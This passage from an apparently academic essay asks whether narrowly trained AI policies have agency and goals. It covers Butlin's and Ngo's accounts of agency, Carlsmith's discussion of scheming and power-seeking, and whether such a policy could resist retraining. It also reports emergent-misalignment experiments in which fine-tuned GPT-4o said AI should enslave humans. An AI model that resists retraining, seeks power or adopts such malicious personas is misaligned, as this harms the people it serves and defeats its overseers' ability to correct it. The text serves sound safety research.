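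Jebari and Lundborg also distinguish a system that broadens itself from one that researchers wrongly believe is specialized when they build it. They consider the second case unlikely but leave a full argument for elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization shows that designers can be wrong about what a system pursues, but the known examples involve the wrong object or place, not a much broader desire than the designers expected.

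AlphaZero is a favorable example for the argument that narrow training rules out agency. It receives board positions and outputs moves, so it has no way to learn about opponents or look for them. A driving policy's inputs and outputs are much less restrictive.

Jebari and Lundborg also give the example of a computer game in which a character must avoid a wolf to save some sheep. They say the computer has only learned a particular sequence of moves that maximizes its score, and that it wouldn't avoid other predators. A tester could check this by changing the maze and the predator. Some policies would probably fail, like the robot gripper that closed on empty space. But the mouse reached the corner in mazes that required different turns, which no single sequence of moves could do. Jebari and Lundborg also say that the computer aims to maximize its score, which attributes to it the desire that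 Drexler says trained systems lack.

### How little agency requires

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning can produce a minimal form of agency. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, though Butlin thinks such a program isn't pursuing anything when it labels a panda.

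He therefore adds a condition about how the system learns. The learning must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it must promote some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

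R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a car earns 1 point for staying in its lane and nothing later. If it moves into the exit lane instead, it earns nothing immediately but can then earn 10 points by taking the exit. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for changing lanes starts at zero, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate rises toward 9, so the car learns to change lanes because that lets it earn the points for taking the exit.

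An imitator could learn the same maneuver by copying a human. Butlin holds that this imitator isn't an agent, even if it behaves exactly like the other car, because it didn't learn from the consequences of its actions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after engineers freeze it, since its history still explains its actions. Butlin accepts that this makes agency depend on the past. He agrees, for example, that an exact replica of a person formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't immediately be an agent.

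Narrow training doesn't rule out agency in this sense. Butlin's main example of an agent, the Atari-playing system DQN, trains on one game at a time and loses its ability to play that game when it trains on another. Gigaflow's driving policy would also qualify, but PlanT 2.0, which imitates an expert, would not. We can infer little from this classification about how either policy would behave on an unfamiliar road. Butlin says his account of goals isn't meant to distinguish goals from habits, so an agent in his sense could act entirely from habit.

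In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes a more demanding form of agency, in which systems use a model of their environment to search ahead. He says we may reasonably call this acting for reasons. The Sokoban network may qualify if its local comparison of paths counts as search.

### Agency in parts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks agency down into six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

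- **Self-awareness:** understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- **Planning:** considering many sequences of actions, including long ones
- **Consequentialism:** choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- **Scale:** taking account of effects over large distances and long periods
- **Coherence:** working as a unit toward the plan it judges best
- **Flexibility:** adapting its plans as circumstances change

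A system can have some features of agency without the others. The Sokoban network plans and drops paths that fail, but only within one puzzle, and researchers have found no sign of self-awareness. Gigaflow's policy is flexible enough to go around an unexpected obstruction, but it has no memory to carry a plan from one step to the next.

Ngo expects these abilities to develop only if training selects for them. He can imagine a system that answers questions no human can answer but has none of the six. But he argues that complex environments, especially competitive ones, favor agents that consider longer plans. He also thinks goals learned on a small scale could later extend to a larger one. Humans evolved in fairly limited surroundings, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries.

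How far a goal can extend depends partly on the concepts it involves. An agent that has learned to amass resources could pursue that goal almost anywhere, but "the top right corner of the maze" has little meaning outside a maze. Limited concepts are a better reason to expect narrow policies to have narrow goals than the number of tasks they trained on, though this reason is weaker for a policy that starts with concepts learned from web data.

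Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether ordinary goal-directedness leads to the dangerous kind. A perfect maximizer would try to control anything that could help it, but a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity. Grace describes a spectrum with a simple thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also controls the windows further along, and, near the other end, one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

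Some systems on this spectrum could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". They might tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect them to find strange new ways of doing it or to make themselves more consistent. In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing systems more like these than like maximizers.

Most of the driving policies that failed on changed roads fit her description of reflexes. The Sokoban network does more than reflexes would, because it finds routes on boards larger than any it was trained on.

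### Four claims about narrow policies

People who ask whether a narrow policy has agency may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

**There is good evidence that a narrowly trained policy can pursue an outcome within its domain.** The mouse reaches the corner by different routes, and researchers can see the Sokoban network revise a path that won't work. These examples don't mean that narrow training usually produces such behavior, since many other policies don't show it.

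There is evidence that narrowly trained policies can pursue the same outcome in new settings, but mostly in settings that resemble their training. Game agents kept pursuing a proxy after it no longer matched the reward. The robot policy π0.7 folded a shirt with arms it had never used for laundry, though its broad pretraining makes this weaker evidence about narrow training. None of these experiments found a policy that pursued a goal from its own task in an unrelated one.

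**It can pursue the outcome over long periods.** The evidence for this is weak, because most of the tasks last seconds or minutes and training often makes distant rewards almost worthless. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a reward an hour away counts for about six millionths of its value (0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰). A car could still drive toward a distant destination for an hour, because its input keeps indicating the way. Keeping a goal without such reminders is harder. The robot arm that was supposed to repeat an action several times lost track after two five-second pauses.

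**It can protect the outcome from change.** The experiments on narrow policies provide no evidence that they can do this. A driving policy would have to detect that engineers might retrain it, predict that retraining would change what it pursues, and have some way to prevent it. Its inputs contain nothing about retraining, and its training never rewarded it for resisting. Avoiding a crash is different because it is part of driving well. The experiments gave policies no way to resist retraining, so they can't show that no narrow policy would. There is still reason to doubt that one would, because these policies seem to lack the necessary information and abilities.

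Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Scheming AIs* about AlphaStar, a program trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to varied situations in ways that lead to winning but is brittle in other ways. To play well as part of a long-term plan for gaining power, it would need to understand its own situation and be much more goal-directed than it is. Carlsmith suggests that the same gap might exist for more advanced systems, though their tasks would also demand more of them.

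Carlsmith also notes that a system's goal may emerge from a mix of rules of thumb, impulses and learned tastes rather than exist as a separate component. Pressure to act quickly in a limited range of situations probably favors this kind of system. For example, a bond trader with good instincts can outperform one who reasons through every trade, but lose that advantage when both switch to cryptocurrency. But he warns that such "messy" systems can still seek power, as humans do.

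### Narrow training on a broad network

Narrow training can have much wider effects on a network that has already learned a great deal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

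It also changed in ways unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate depends on the questions, however. The original experiment found a rate of only 6 percent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

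The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the code seems to reveal. But Nadaf didn't find this contrast in a model with 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the educational version led to misaligned answers at least as often as fine-tuning on the original (4.5 to 8.0 percent against 1.8 to 5.2 percent).

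Betley and colleagues call the new behavior "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. A model that gives dangerous advice in one answer and praises Nazis in another isn't necessarily working toward any particular outcome. So the experiment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that it creates a broad goal.

One explanation is that the model can already imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning strengthens the malicious ones. To test this, Nadaf had a model process the same responses twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two runs was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random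 pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model, but removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior. Because the model had already been trained to follow instructions, the experiment doesn't show that the pattern came from pretraining. Betley and colleagues found the broad effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect doesn't require later safety training.

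Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four other models. Fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and artificially strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, part of the change comes from losing that ability rather than from adopting a malicious character.

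The effect doesn't depend on human characters or text from the web. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two acceptable kinds of answer. After pretraining the network on all the tasks, they taught it to prefer one kind everywhere, then retrained it to prefer the other on a single task in a single setting. The new preference spread to other settings, especially for tasks the network had learned well. It spread less to other tasks, particularly dissimilar ones.

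How much narrow training can change a network's behavior depends on what the network learned earlier. A policy trained from scratch on one video game produces no political opinions or medical advice that further training could alter. Gigaflow's policy learned many driving styles, so further training on reckless merging might also make it reckless at red lights, but the change would be confined to driving.

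Narrow training is more likely to have broad effects on vision-language-action models, because their pretraining covered far more than driving or robotics. Experimenters could fine-tune one copy of such a model to roll through stop signs on public roads and another to make the same movements on what its instructions describe as a closed test track. They could then compare how the two copies answer questions or handle a kitchen knife. If only the first copy became careless in these other tasks, the training would have changed more than its driving. To find out whether it had also acquired a goal, experimenters would still have to change the situation and see what outcome it pursued.
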